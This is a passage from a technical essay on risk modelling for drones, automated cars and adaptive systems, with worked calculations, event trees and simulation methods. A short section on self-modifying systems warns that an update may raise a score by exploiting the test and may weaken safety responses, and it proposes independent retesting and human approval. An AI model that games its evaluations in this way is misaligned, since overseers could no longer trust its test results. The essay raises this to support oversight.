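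Height also affects where the drone lands. In one version of the model, it is most likely to land directly below the point of failure, and the possible landing points spread out in proportion to the height. From 50 metres, the drone has a 1% chance of landing on the patch directly below. From 100 metres, the chance is 0.26%.

In another version, the drone keeps moving forward as it falls and lands about 28 metres ahead for every 100 metres of height. The formula in effect gives each patch the probability that would apply if the drone were flying straight towards it. This is reasonable for a worst-case map, but the probabilities for all patches add up to about 7.6 instead of one, so an analyst who summed them would count every crash more than seven times.

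The injury term hardly matters for such a heavy drone because, by the paper's formulas, a fall from above about five metres is practically certain to cause a serious injury, such as a major skull fracture, to anyone it hits. The number of people matters much more. Gao and colleagues put the density on the pavements at 0.15 people per square metre at 5 p.m., half that at noon and a tenth at 10 p.m. They estimated these figures from research on crowds and mobile-phone data because no public data on this neighbourhood were detailed enough.

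### The lowest safe height

From these terms Gao and colleagues calculate how high the drone must fly to keep the risk to any one patch below one in 100 million per flight hour. In the evening rush hour the answer is about 125 metres. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. A patch of four square metres holds 0.6 people on average, and a drone that loses control at 125 metres has a 0.17% chance of landing on it:

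0.00001 × 0.00167 × 0.6 ≈ 0.00000001

The legal limit for such drones is 122 metres, so on these assumptions one could not lawfully fly over the pavements at any height at 5 p.m. About 40 metres would be enough at 10 p.m., or at 5 p.m. for a drone that failed a tenth as often. The required height grows with the square root of both the failure rate and the density of people, so cutting either tenfold lowers it only about threefold. Above traffic lanes the worst-case height is about 60 metres, because the harm there is a damaged windscreen that could cause a crash, and windscreens cover only a small part of the road.

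These heights are less reassuring than they look, because the map records only the risk to the worst-affected patch. Flying higher reduces that risk by spreading the possible landing points over more patches, but the drone still has to land somewhere. If a rush-hour crowd filled the whole area below, a loss of control would injure 0.6 people on average from any height in the model. At one failure in 100,000 hours, that is six injuries per million flight hours, 600 times the limit for a single patch. Real streets have buildings and gaps between people, so the actual figure would be lower. Still, an estimate of incident risk must add up the risk across all the patches, because the maximum measures only how much risk the operator imposes on people in any one spot.

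### Seoul by the hour

Most earlier drone models took the number of people on the ground from a census, which counts them where they live. Oh and Yoon (2022), in *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations*, used hourly data on where people in Seoul actually were. Their formula for the risk per flight hour in cell *i* at time *t* is

*r* = *n* × (1 − *S*) × *P*_fatal × *P*_failure

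where *n* is the number of people in the cell at that time and *S* is the share of its area that buildings cover. The drone in their example weighs 1.1 kilograms and flies at 20 metres. Oh and Yoon assume 30.23 failures per million flight hours, a figure from an earlier reliability study, and an 8–10% chance that the falling drone kills an unsheltered person it hits. They mark the airspace above a cell as restricted if the risk exceeds 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

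| District and population data | Share of airspace restricted |
|---|---|
| Jung (commercial), residents | 2.58% |
| Jung, people present at 3–4 a.m. | 2.32% |
| Jung, people present at 1–2 p.m. | 36.07% |
| Mapo (residential), residents | 14.15% |
| Mapo, people present at 3–4 a.m. | 15.38% |
| Mapo, people present at 1–2 p.m. | 12.33% |

In the commercial district, the hourly data restrict airspace in the early afternoon, and census data would have left more than 90% of that airspace open. In the residential district, the two sources differ little at any hour.

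The results for Mapo also reveal a weakness in the formula, which treats the share of land without buildings as the share of people outdoors. Mapo's restricted share peaks at 16.61% between midnight and 1 a.m., when most residents are presumably indoors. A block of flats may cover half of its cell and contain nearly everyone in the cell, but the formula would count half of the cell's people as outdoors. Using hourly data for *n* doesn't correct this, because the chance of being outdoors also changes with the hour.

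The restricted share is sensitive to other modelling choices too. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (Oh, Yoon and Kim, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, studied Jung with the same drone weight, failure rate, fatality range and threshold. It found that 6.59% of the airspace would be restricted at 3–4 a.m. and 8.91% at 1–2 p.m. It assumed a height of 30 metres instead of 20, which can't explain the difference because both papers use a fatality rate of 8–10%. The later paper divides the district into hexagonal cells, which may be part of the reason. When many cells lie close to the threshold, small modelling changes can greatly change the share above it, so the map of *r* is more informative than the percentage.

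Oh and Yoon's sensitivity analysis measures population in people per square metre. If *n* has that unit, the drone reaches the threshold at about one unsheltered person per 27 square metres. Using that unit in the formula amounts to assuming that a falling drone endangers one square metre of ground. The threshold also doesn't account for the number of flights, as Oh and Yoon acknowledge. At a risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour, one flight hour a day would mean a death about every 27,000 years, while 1,000 flight hours a day would mean one about every 27 years.

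### The same blind spell on two roads

The danger beneath a drone depends mostly on who is there when it lands. A car that stops seeing does no harm unless something needs to be seen before it recovers. If such hazards arise at random at a rate *μ* and perception fails for a time *τ*, the conditional incident probability is roughly

*q* = (1 − e^(−*μτ*)) × *c*

where *c* is the probability of a crash if a hazard arises while the car cannot see. Suppose perception fails for two seconds. On an empty road with one hazard an hour, the chance that a hazard falls within those two seconds is about 0.06%. At a busy junction with one every ten seconds, it is 18%. The same failure is therefore over 300 times as likely to matter at the junction, before any difference in *c*.

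Popov and colleagues used a model that moves a car between eight driving states to test how much the location of perception failures matters. They assumed that perception failed to detect one hazard in 1,000 in one kind of place at a time, and that the car otherwise responded perfectly. At speeds above 15 metres per second (54 km/h), failures between intersections led to more serious accidents than failures at intersections. At lower speeds, failures at intersections led to more of the minor accidents. They conclude that a developer should improve perception on fast, open roads first.

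That ranking combines the danger of each overlooked hazard with how often hazards arise in each place, and the model's treatment of frequency is questionable. Popov and colleagues estimated the rate of each transition from how long cars took to make it, and they note in their appendix that the model initially ignores how often cars made each transition. Of 3,111 recorded exits from fast driving without braking inside an intersection, only two led directly to fast braking there. If the published rates competed in the usual way, about a quarter of exits would do so. A developer should recalculate the ranking with corrected rates before using it to decide how to spend money.

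The driving policy, the software that decides how to respond to what the car perceives, had the largest effect in the model. With perfect perception and a policy that failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour while the car faced a hazard, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving was about 1.2% for a serious accident and slightly over 2% for a minor one. With a perfect policy and perception that missed one hazard in 1,000, the probabilities were 0.1% and 0.12%.

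When both perception and the policy could fail, the result depended almost entirely on how often the policy failed when hazards were detected on time. Making the policy 1,000 times as likely to fail after a late detection had no visible effect, because late detections were so rare. Perception overlooked at most one hazard in 10,000 in these runs, and Popov and colleagues describe such figures as very optimistic. If the policy fails 100 times as often after a late detection, and late hazards last as long as others, then late detections account for 1% of policy failures when one hazard in 10,000 is detected late and 92% when one in ten is. Perception could therefore matter far more in a real car than it does in the model.

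Popov and colleagues also found that the length of the delay in late detections hardly mattered, largely because most of their experiments with late detections assumed that no accident could happen until the car had noticed the hazard. Yet a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 12 metres in 0.8 seconds, the model's average delay on a fast, open road.

### Failures on demand and continuous failures

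A steering failure can cause a crash on any road, but a car can overlook a pedestrian only where there is one. BMW's engineers and their co-authors make a similar distinction in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025), which describes the methods behind the company's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They model failures in "discrete mode" separately from failures in "continuous mode". Engineers often say that a discrete-mode component works on demand.

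For a component that works on demand, the analyst counts demands. In the notation used for the drone, its contribution to the risk of a trip is approximately

*R*_D = Σ *D*(*s*) *p*(*s*) *q*(*s*)

where *D*(*s*) is the expected number of demands in place *s*, *p*(*s*) is the probability that the component fails when needed there, and *q*(*s*) is the probability of an incident if it does. For a component that works continuously, the analyst counts time:

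*R*_C = Σ *λ*(*s*) *T*(*s*) *q*(*s*)

where *λ*(*s*) is the failure rate in place *s* and *T*(*s*) is the time spent there.

The two kinds of failure can pose their greatest risk in different places. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car once an hour in town and once in 1,000 hours on a motorway. The car fails to detect one in 10,000 of these pedestrians in time, and half of these failures injure someone. The risk is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour in town and 5 × 10⁻⁸ on the motorway, which is 1,000 times lower. Now suppose the steering fails once in ten million hours and injures someone in 20% of cases in town and, because of the higher speed, in 80% on the motorway. That risk is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour in town and 8 × 10⁻⁸ on the motorway, which is four times higher.

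A developer can also choose where the system operates. BMW's system operates only in motorway traffic jams, where pedestrians are rare, and only at up to 60 km/h. This restriction reduces both *D* for pedestrians and *q* for steering failures without changing the components.

Counting demands also makes testing easier. In an example that Werling and colleagues chose for clarity, not realism, three sensors look for pedestrians and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. Werling and colleagues estimate the sensors' failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, which gives a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ that at least two fail together. Supporting the same figure by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

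This hundredfold reduction depends on the sensors failing independently, and a bad location can make them fail together, as rain did for the two detectors described earlier. If all the misses happened at badly lit junctions, which account for a tenth of encounters, the probability that the car doesn't brake would rise tenfold, to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, even though each sensor's overall miss rate would be unchanged. Nobody would notice unless the tests recorded where each miss happened.

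### False perceptions at an intersection

For perception failures in traffic, the value of *q* usually comes from simulation. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the driving software a false picture of its surroundings and observe whether the car crashes. They call these false pictures hallucinations, by analogy with the false but plausible outputs of language models. In a real example they show, a car's software turned an insect on a rear camera into a giant fly in its all-round view.

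They alter the information that passes from perception to control, whereas DriveFI, the fault-injection tool described earlier, corrupted variables throughout the driving software. Because the change is made after perception, the same test works for a car with cameras and for one with laser sensors. It can also add vehicles that do not exist, which some earlier models of perception errors could not do because they worked by altering objects already in the simulated scene.

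Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles crossed its path. Perception was normal in 8,695 simulations, and the researchers injected one of six types of hallucination into the other 9,661.

| Hallucination | What changes in the car's picture | Effect on collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A vehicle is absent | Significantly higher odds |
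| Blind region | Part of the scene is absent | Significantly higher odds |
| Angular drift | Vehicles appear in the wrong direction | Significantly higher odds |
| Phantom perception | A non-existent vehicle appears | Significantly higher odds |
| Latency | The picture arrives late | Significantly higher odds |
| Linear drift | Vehicles appear shifted in position | No significant increase |

Linear drift reduced the smallest distance between the car and the nearest vehicle but did not clearly cause more collisions. In heavier traffic, the same loss of distance might well cause crashes.

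Estimating risk from these results requires the baseline runs, because some cars may crash at such an intersection even with perfect perception. The hallucination causes only the increase over the baseline. Statistical significance alone doesn't show that this increase is large, since even a small increase can be significant with thousands of runs.

All the runs took place at one kind of intersection, so they give *q* for that place only. A phantom vehicle might cause a very different accident on a motorway, where sudden braking could lead to a collision from behind. The experiment also leaves out how often each hallucination occurs. Since it is independent of the component that failed, the analyst has to add up the possible causes:

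*λₕ* = Σ *λ_f* × P(*h* | *f*)

where *λ_f* is the rate of fault *f* and P(*h* | *f*) is the probability that this fault produces hallucination *h*. A missed vehicle could result from mud on a lens, a broken cable or a detector that does badly in rain, and each of these has its own rate and its own map.

### When failures are likelier in dangerous places

Most of these models let harm vary by location but assume the same failure rate everywhere. Oh and Yoon assume a constant rate, as do all seven earlier drone models in their comparison. The framework of Gao and colleagues allows the rate to depend on wind, temperature, buildings and the stage of flight, but each of their Chicago maps uses a single rate. Popov and colleagues mostly give perception the same failure probability in every driving state where it can fail, though they note that a dangerous environment may also be harder to perceive.

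If failures become more common where they do more harm, multiplying the average failure rate by the average harm gives too low a risk. For rare failures during a trip of length *T*,

*R*_F ≈ *T* × [*λ̄* *q̄* + Cov(*λ*, *q*)]

where *λ̄* and *q̄* are averages over the trip, and the covariance is positive if *λ* tends to be high when *q* is high. The effect can be large. In the drone example, the camera fails on one flight in 1,000 and the drone spends five of its 30 minutes over the town. The table keeps the number of failures fixed and changes only where they happen.

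| When the camera fails | Injuries from failures per ten million flights |
|---|---|
| Equally likely at every minute | 37 |
| Three times as likely per minute over the town | 78 |
| A third as likely per minute over the town | 17 |
| Only over the town | 200 |

An operator who knew only the overall failure rate could not tell these cases apart. In the last case the risk from failures is more than five times the constant-rate estimate. No pattern with the same number of failures could be worse, because the town is the most dangerous place on the route.

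There are good reasons to expect some positive covariance in cities. The model by Betti Sorbelli and colleagues includes the quality of the drone's radio link to mobile-phone towers, and buildings make a clear line of sight to a tower less likely. Flying higher improves the line of sight, but in one of the experiments they cite, drones also switched between towers more often at greater heights. Betti Sorbelli and colleagues assume a switch succeeds only half the time. Flying higher, which reduces the risk to each patch in Chicago, could therefore increase the chance of losing the link.

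Their model, however, keeps the radio link separate from the probability of a crash, *P*_event. It scores each step of a route by multiplying the link quality by 1 − *R*(*c*), where *R*(*c*) is the ground risk. If *R*(*c*) is about 10⁻⁷, the ground risk changes the score by about one part in ten million, so the radio link determines almost the whole route. Letting a poor signal raise *P*_event would represent the danger better. The planner could then minimise the expected number of deaths along the route.

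Evidence about how failure rates differ between places is scarce and sometimes contradictory. For example, two papers disagree about the rates that Stevenson and colleagues assumed in 2015. Oh and Yoon report them as one accident in 100,000 flight hours in suburbs and one in 10,000 in cities, which makes accidents ten times as common in cities. Gao and colleagues report them as 100,000 hours between failures in suburbs and a million in cities, so failures would be only a tenth as common in cities.

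Operators could settle this question for their own fleets by recording the place, weather and stage of flight for every failure, along with the hours flown in each. Test flights alone may not be enough, because testers have good reason to fly over empty land. A failure rate from those flights would leave out whatever makes the drone less reliable between tall buildings, so it would be too low for the part of the route with the most people below.

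## Modelling systems that adapt after a failure

In the drone calculations so far, a camera failure over the town injures someone with probability 0.02 if the drone carries on descending. Many systems, however, change their behaviour when a component fails. A drone may climb away, a car may hand over to its driver, and a language-model agent may call a broken tool again. The probability of an incident then depends on how often the system detects the failure, whether its response works and how long the response takes.

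A single conditional incident probability averaged over all these possibilities would still give the correct total, by the law of total probability, but only for one design. Making the failure detector more sensitive would change this average even if the camera stayed the same, and would also change what happens on flights where the camera works.

### An event tree for the drone

Analysts set out the possibilities in an event tree, a diagram that starts with one event and branches wherever things could go differently. For a camera failure, the tree branches on whether the drone detects the failure and then on whether its fallback works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding up the paths gives the conditional incident probability:

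*q* = (1 − *d*) *q*ᵤ + *d* [*w* *q*_w + (1 − *w*) *q*_f]

Here *d* is the probability that the drone detects the failure, and *w* is the probability that the fallback works once it starts. The probability of injury is *q*ᵤ if the drone misses the failure, *q*_w if the fallback works and *q*_f if it doesn't.

Suppose the drone detects 90% of camera failures over the town and responds by climbing away and flying home on satellite positioning. This response works nine times in ten, and nobody is injured when it does. When it fails, the probability of injury remains 0.02, so the probability of injury after a detected failure is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002.

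| After a camera failure over the town | Share of failures | Injury probability | Injuries per ten million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detected | 10% | 0.02 | 3.33 |
| Detected, fallback works | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Detected, fallback fails | 9% | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| All failures over the town | 100% | 0.0038 | 6.33 |

Without the fallback, the town accounts for 33.33 injuries per ten million flights. The fallback reduces the drone's total risk, including the other places and the flights with no failure, from 4.22 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.52 × 10⁻⁶.

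Each probability in the tree has to be conditional on the branches before it. Engineers might find that the climb works 99 times in 100 on a drone with no faults. If some camera failures come from a power fault that also disables the satellite receiver, the climb will work less often after a camera failure. The 90% therefore has to come from tests with a failed camera, and those tests have to include failures whose causes also disable other components.

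### Fallbacks that start for no reason

The drone can also divert when nothing is wrong. Suppose the detector triggers the fallback on one healthy flight in 1,000, and each needless diversion injures someone with probability 0.001, perhaps because the drone lands somewhere unfamiliar. This adds ten injuries per ten million flights and brings the total back up to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. (A false alarm is a failure of the detector, so it needs its own entry in the list of failure scenarios.)

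The drone is still 40% safer than it was without a fallback, but most of its diversions are now unnecessary. In 100,000 flights, the fallback starts about 15 times over the town because the camera has failed and about 100 times because of a false alarm. If false alarms occurred on more than one healthy flight in 370, the fallback would cause more injuries than it prevented.

An operator who tested only healthy drones would reject the design with the fallback, even though it is the safer of the two overall. While the camera works, the fallback can only do harm, and it triples the probability of injury on healthy flights from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

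Engineers can also use the tree to set the detector's sensitivity. Detecting 99% of failures instead of 90% would prevent another 2.7 injuries per ten million flights. The extra sensitivity is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than 27 additional needless diversions per 100,000 flights. A team that measured only the detection rate could not tell whether it had made the detector too sensitive.

### How long recovery takes

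An event tree records whether the fallback works but not how long the drone is in danger first. The integral over a scenario that Hulse uses, which appeared in the earlier calculations, takes this time into account. It is the area under a resilience curve, which plots a quantity of interest, *r*, before, during and after an event. For a scenario *s*, the integral and the resulting risk are

Res(*s*) = ∫ *r*(*t*, *s*) d*t*

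*R* = E[Res(*s*)]

The quantity *r* can be almost anything, such as a fleet's delivery capacity or the danger to people on the ground. But the second equation gives a risk only if *r* represents a loss, so an analyst who starts with delivery capacity must first convert it into capacity lost. Hulse therefore treats resilience as a way to examine how a measure responds to an event, and sees little meaning in saying that a spacecraft has a resilience of 7.

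For the drone, suppose the rate *r* at which a blind descent over the town injures people is 0.0005 per second. A drone without a fallback descends blind for 40 seconds, which gives an injury probability of about 0.02. With the fallback, a drone that has detected the failure escapes at once nine times in ten and otherwise descends blind for the full 40 seconds. It spends an average of four seconds in danger, and 4 × 0.0005 gives the 0.002 in the tree.

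When the danger is constant, only the average time spent blind matters, so a fallback that averages four seconds, usually working at once but sometimes not at all, is just as safe as one that always takes four seconds. If the danger grew in proportion to the time spent blind, the first fallback would injure ten times as many people as the second.

Integrating can also give the same total to failures with different consequences. A delivery fleet that loses half its capacity for two hours has the same total loss as one that stops completely for an hour, although only the second would leave urgent medicine undelivered. An analyst who cares about this difference should choose an *r* that grows faster than the lost capacity, or count a complete stop as an incident.

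### Markov and semi-Markov models

A Markov model can represent the same process. The drone's states might be working normally, descending blind, flying home without a camera, and being involved in an accident. While it descends blind, it could recover or injure someone. If recovery has a rate of 0.25 per second, so that it takes four seconds on average, the probability of an injury coming first is

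0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.25) ≈ 0.002

The state of flying home without a camera is useful because it records that the drone has recovered but remains degraded. If the satellite receiver then fails, the drone has nothing left to navigate with, so the model can assign that failure a much higher probability of injury than the same failure would have on a flight with no earlier fault.

In a Markov model, the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state, so a drone that has been blind for 30 seconds is as likely to recover in the next second as one that has just lost its camera. Real recovery software seldom behaves like this. For example, a three-second self-test cannot finish in the first second. A semi-Markov model lets the chance of leaving a state depend on the time already spent in it, but the analyst then seems to need the whole distribution of recovery times for every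 kind of fault.

For very reliable systems, the averages can be enough. White, in *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers flight-control computers that must have less than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Demonstrating this by flying, at a confidence level to match, would take 1,000 aircraft more than 20,000 years. White instead follows each sequence of faults that could bring the system down and proves an upper bound on its probability. In a slightly simplified form, the bound is

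P(sequence by time *T*) ≤ *W*(*T*) × Π *αⱼ* *mⱼ*

*W*(*T*) is the probability that all the faults that can occur at any time have occurred by time *T*. The product covers the faults that must occur while the system is still recovering from an earlier one. For each of these, *αⱼ* is its rate and *mⱼ* is the average time the system spends in that recovery. The bound doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution of recovery times.

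White applies this to a hypothetical design with seven computers and 42 links between them. Permanent faults occur somewhere in the system at a rate of 0.000427 per hour, and faults of all kinds, including temporary ones, at 0.0047 per hour. One dangerous sequence is a permanent fault, a second permanent fault before the system has recovered from the first, and any third fault later in the flight. White allows four seconds for the recovery, twice the estimated average, which gives

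½ × 10² × 0.000427² × 0.0047 × (4/3,600) ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹

If recovery took four minutes, the probability bound for this sequence alone would be 2.9 × 10⁻⁹, which is over the limit. With recovery times of a few seconds, the bounds for all sequences in the model add up to 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit.

Confirming the inputs would take 257,442 injected faults. At ten seconds each, the tests would take about a month, compared with 20,000 years of flying. The design is hypothetical, so nobody has run the experiment. White also notes that the usual approximation for the error in an average may be inaccurate at such extreme confidence levels.

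The result covers hardware only, and its conditions would be difficult to meet with learned components. The bound is close to the true probability only if faults are rare and recovery is fast, whereas a perception model may miss one person in 100. White also uses arguments from the design to show that the system tolerates any two faults, and engineers can rarely construct such arguments for large neural networks. In the third-fault case that matters most, the system must mishandle no more than one fault in 1,000, which would be hard to achieve when the fault is a plausible wrong output.

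Failures with a common cause are a further difficulty. White's theorem can include them, but the worked example has only single-component faults. A shared cause that disabled three of the seven computers at once would use up the entire failure allowance, even if it occurred only once in ten billion hours.

### Simulators that branch

The drone's event tree has two branching points in a fixed order, but in flight the order can vary. The camera might fail, recover and fail again, and by then the battery may be too low for the trip home. Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment uses a simulator to work out which sequences are possible and when each event happens.

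One version is the dynamic event tree, in which a simulator runs until it reaches an uncertain event, then copies the simulation for each possible result and continues every copy. Each copy has its own probability. Hejase, Kurt and colleagues (2018), in *The Backtracking Process Algorithm*, contrast this with an ordinary event tree, in which the analyst decides the order of events. The simulator can therefore find sequences the analyst hadn't thought of, if the model contains the physics and failure modes that produce them.

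The number of branches grows very quickly. With three possible results at each of 20 points, there are about 3.5 billion paths. *Supervised dynamic probabilistic risk assessment* (2022), a literature review, calls this the state explosion problem and says it usually makes these methods impractical. The review compares remedies by computing time, how easily an analyst can trace a result to its causes, and how much of the range of possible states they cover.

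Random simulation avoids the explosion because each run follows a single path. But studying rare incidents still requires forcing failures and weighting the results, as in the simulations of single failures.

Hejase and colleagues work backwards instead. Most paths that start from a healthy drone end safely, so their method starts from the unwanted event and looks for the states that could have led to it. It first divides the possible states into cells. For a drone, a cell might specify a range of altitudes, a range of distances along the route, the time since the radio link was lost and the condition of the link. To find out where the drone could go from one cell, the method simulates a single time step from several points inside it. The probability of moving from cell *j*′ with component condition *n*′ to cell *j* with condition *n* is

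P(*j*, *n* | *j*′, *n*′) = *g*(*j* | *j*′, *n*′) × *h*(*n* | *n*′, *j*′ → *j*)

Here *g* is the share of the simulated points that end up in cell *j*, and *h* is the probability that the components change condition during the step. The method then traces paths back from the unwanted event, one step at a time, and drops any path whose probability falls below a chosen limit.

In the example, a drone loses its radio link and the unwanted event is a departure from the flight plan. One path the method finds begins with a temporary loss of the link. The link returns, then fails permanently after another 100 seconds, and one step later the drone is off its flight plan. This path has a probability of 0.84%, given the starting cell. To get a risk per flight, the analyst would still need to know how often drones are in that cell.

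The example is coarse. Each step lasts 100 seconds, during which a drone flying at 40 to 60 metres per second covers four to six kilometres. The method assumes that components change condition only between steps, so a link that dropped and returned within one step would not appear. It also assumes that the next step doesn't depend on the drone's history, but analysts can include relevant history in the cell, as the example does with the time since the link was lost. Shorter steps and smaller cells would be more realistic, but they would bring back the explosion in the number of possibilities.

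Dropping unlikely paths can also make the risk estimate too low. If the limit is one in a million and the method drops 10,000 paths just below it, the estimate could leave out a total probability of almost 1%. An analyst can add up the probabilities of the dropped paths to get an upper bound on what is missing.

Hejase and colleagues keep larger problems manageable by dividing the mission into phases. For a drone that ices up while cruising and then has to land, they built separate models of the cruise, the two stages of descent and the final flare, and worked back from a failed landing. In another study, they found sequences that led a ground vehicle to hit obstacles, corrected its emergency responses and ran the analysis again. The second run found no significant sequence of that kind, but it used the same model and so had the same omissions.

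### Failure rates that change after a first failure

One failure can make others more likely. Otani, Christian and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Methods for Cyclical and Coupled Systems with Changing Failure Rates*, give the example of a computer that controls a small nuclear reactor. The computer fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour while its cooling system works and 0.005 per hour after the cooling system fails.

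Over 500 hours, the computer would have a 39% chance of failing if its failure rate stayed at the lower value and a 92% chance if it stayed at the higher one. If the cooling failed after 250 hours, the chance would be 78%. An analyst who took the computer's failure rate from records of well-cooled machines would estimate 39% instead of 78% in that case. The same error could occur with a drone whose remaining sensors have to work harder on the flight home.

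A random simulation usually draws each component's failure time at the start of a run, so it has to revise that time when the rate changes. For constant rates, the method of Otani and colleagues reduces to

*t*_new = *t*_c + (*t*_old − *t*_c) × *λ*₁/*λ*₂

where *t*_c is the time of the change, *t*_old is the failure time drawn at the start, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the old and new rates. Suppose the simulation had scheduled the computer to fail at hour 900 and the cooling fails at hour 400. The remaining 500 hours shrink to 100, so the computer fails at hour 500.

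The revised failure time has to use the same random number as the original. The paper's instructions could be read as putting a new random number into the same formula and treating any result in the past as an immediate failure. Under that reading, about a third of the computers in this example that had survived 400 hours would fail at the same moment as the cooling.

If failure rates are constant, drawing a new failure time from the higher rate is also correct, because the component doesn't age. But for a component that wears out, a new draw would amount to replacing it with a new one, so Otani and colleagues use new draws only for real replacements and for separate components such as a backup computer.

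### A recovery module that made driving worse

In the event tree, the fallback is something an engineer can add without changing the rest of the system. A simulated driving experiment from July 2026 suggests that this assumption is risky. In *CRRL*, Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026) started with a driving policy that had learned by trial and error, with rewards for good driving. The policy often got stuck, spending 27% to 67% of its time stationary, depending on the road.

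The researchers added a recovery module that takes over when the car collides with something, leaves the road or barely moves for more than 50 time steps. The module chooses from a few combinations of steering and throttle, some of which reverse the car. They tested four conditions, with 20 drives on each of three roads. The table gives the average reward, their measure of driving quality.

| Condition | Driving policy | Recovery module | Straight road | Roundabout | T-junction |
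|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | None | 92.4 | 56.6 | −48.0 |
| B | Original | Tries actions in a fixed order | −44.3 | −3.9 | −66.7 |
| C | Retrained | Tries actions in a fixed order | 50.7 | 98.6 | −4.3 |
| D | Retrained | Picks the action with the lowest predicted risk | 34.1 | 69.9 | 31.7 |

Giving the original policy a recovery module lowered its reward on all three roads, but the drop was statistically significant only on the straight road. Fatima and colleagues suggest that the policy had never encountered such interventions. Once the module had freed the car, the policy would repeat the actions that got it stuck.

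For conditions C and D, the researchers trained the policy further with the module running. During recoveries, the policy received a bonus for actions that a causal model predicted were unlikely to lead to failure. This model was a network of probabilities linking variables such as speed, steering and collisions, fitted to driving logs. On every road, condition C had a higher reward than B and the car travelled significantly further. Condition D also used the causal model to choose recovery actions during the drive, but this added little. Of the 15 comparisons between C and D, only the reward at the T-junction differed significantly, and one such result could easily be chance.

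Fatima and colleagues credit causal training for the improvement from B to C. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of causal training from the effect of practice, because C's policy had trained alongside the recovery module and B's had not. A fifth condition, with the same extra training but no causal bonus, would have separated the two.

The car collided more often in condition C than in condition A, where it had no recovery module. The average number of collisions per drive rose from 0.85 to 3.95 on the straight road, from 0.75 to 5.30 at the roundabout and from 1.00 to 2.55 at the T-junction. The car also drove further in C, but collisions per 100 metres still rose more than fourfold on the first two roads and by about 70% at the T-junction. At the roundabout, condition C had the best reward of all the conditions but about seven times as many collisions as A.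 An analyst who defined an incident as a collision would therefore prefer the car with no recovery module, even though it got stuck.

Some of this increase may come from how the simulation counts collisions. A collision can end a drive, and condition A never averages more than one collision per drive. If a collision ended the drive in A but only triggered the recovery module in C, the car in C had more opportunities to collide again. The probability of at least one collision per drive would be a fairer comparison, and it is also the quantity needed to estimate risk.

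The experiment has limited use as a source of conditional probabilities because it used one simulated map in fixed weather and the researchers didn't disable any components. It does give a good reason to test a fallback together with the system that will use it, since the event tree for condition B would have looked better on paper than the one for A.

### Systems that change themselves

Conditions B and C had the same recovery module and differed only in the driving policy, yet the share of time the car spent stuck at the T-junction was 59% in B and 33% in C. Testing the module with B's policy would have been a poor guide to how it worked with C's. The same problem arises whenever a system learns from its own experience or rewrites its own instructions. The changed system may respond differently to the same failure, so its conditional incident probability may change, and tests of the old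 version may no longer apply.

It helps to separate temporary changes from lasting ones. If a drone chooses a new route home after a camera failure, that choice is part of the behaviour under test, and a simulation of the current version will include it. If the drone stores what it learned and flies differently next week, it is a new version.

When a system modifies itself and keeps the change, Pan and colleagues propose treating that change as a repair. Reliability engineers already compare how often a machine fails before and after a repair. The operator of the AI system would record what changed, give the new configuration a version number, test it independently and compare its failures per unit of use with those of the previous version. A person would have to approve any change with serious consequences.

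Independent testing matters because the system may evaluate its own changes poorly. Pan and colleagues warn that an update can damage existing abilities, and that a higher score may come from exploiting the test. An ordinary repair targets a known fault, whereas a self-update aimed at faster deliveries might weaken the response to a failed camera as a side effect. The operator therefore has to retest failures that the update was not meant to address.

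Pan and colleagues don't say how much simulation this testing requires, but the drone example gives a rough idea. Suppose the operator wants to know whether an update has doubled the probability of injury after a detected camera failure, from 0.002 to 0.004. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change needs about 9,200 simulated failures for each version. With ten failure scenarios of similar difficulty and a new version every week, that comes to about 4.8 million simulations a year.

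At one second each, these simulated flights would take 55 days of computing, which is feasible, but making the same number of real flights would not be. Even in simulation, the 520 comparisons would produce about 26 false alarms a year if none of the updates had changed anything, and someone would have to investigate each one.

Waiting for evidence from real flights would take too long. With a million flights a year, the drone's camera fails over the town about 167 times, and these failures injure fewer than one person a year. An update that doubled that injury rate would go unnoticed through dozens of later versions. Failures without injuries are more common and would reveal some problems sooner, but they cannot show whether the fallback still protects people.

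Pan and colleagues call for retesting only the parts that a change affects. This saves a lot of work when an update alters one tool or permission, but much less when engineers retrain a neural network, because they can seldom tell which of its responses have changed. Analysts could also give old results less weight, for example by counting 9,200 earlier tests as 900, but the right weight depends on how much the system has changed, which is what retesting is meant to find out.

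An operator could instead allow the system to keep changes only once a month. That would cut testing by more than three quarters and give each version more time in service, but the system would run for longer with flaws it had already learned to correct.

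## Updating the estimate while the system runs

An estimate made before deployment is an average over rain and sunshine, occupied gardens and empty ones, working cameras and broken ones. Once a drone is in the air, its operator knows some of these things and can replace the average with an estimate for the flight in progress:

*R*_now = Σ P(*s* | observations) × *q*(*s*)

Here *s* is a possible condition of the drone and its surroundings, such as "camera failed, descending over the town", and *q*(*s*) is the probability of an incident during the rest of the flight, given that condition. The analyst can compute *q*(*s*) in advance by simulation, and can use the method of Herd and colleagues to get a learned component's failure probability for each situation. During the flight, only the probabilities of the conditions need to change.

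### What an alarm changes

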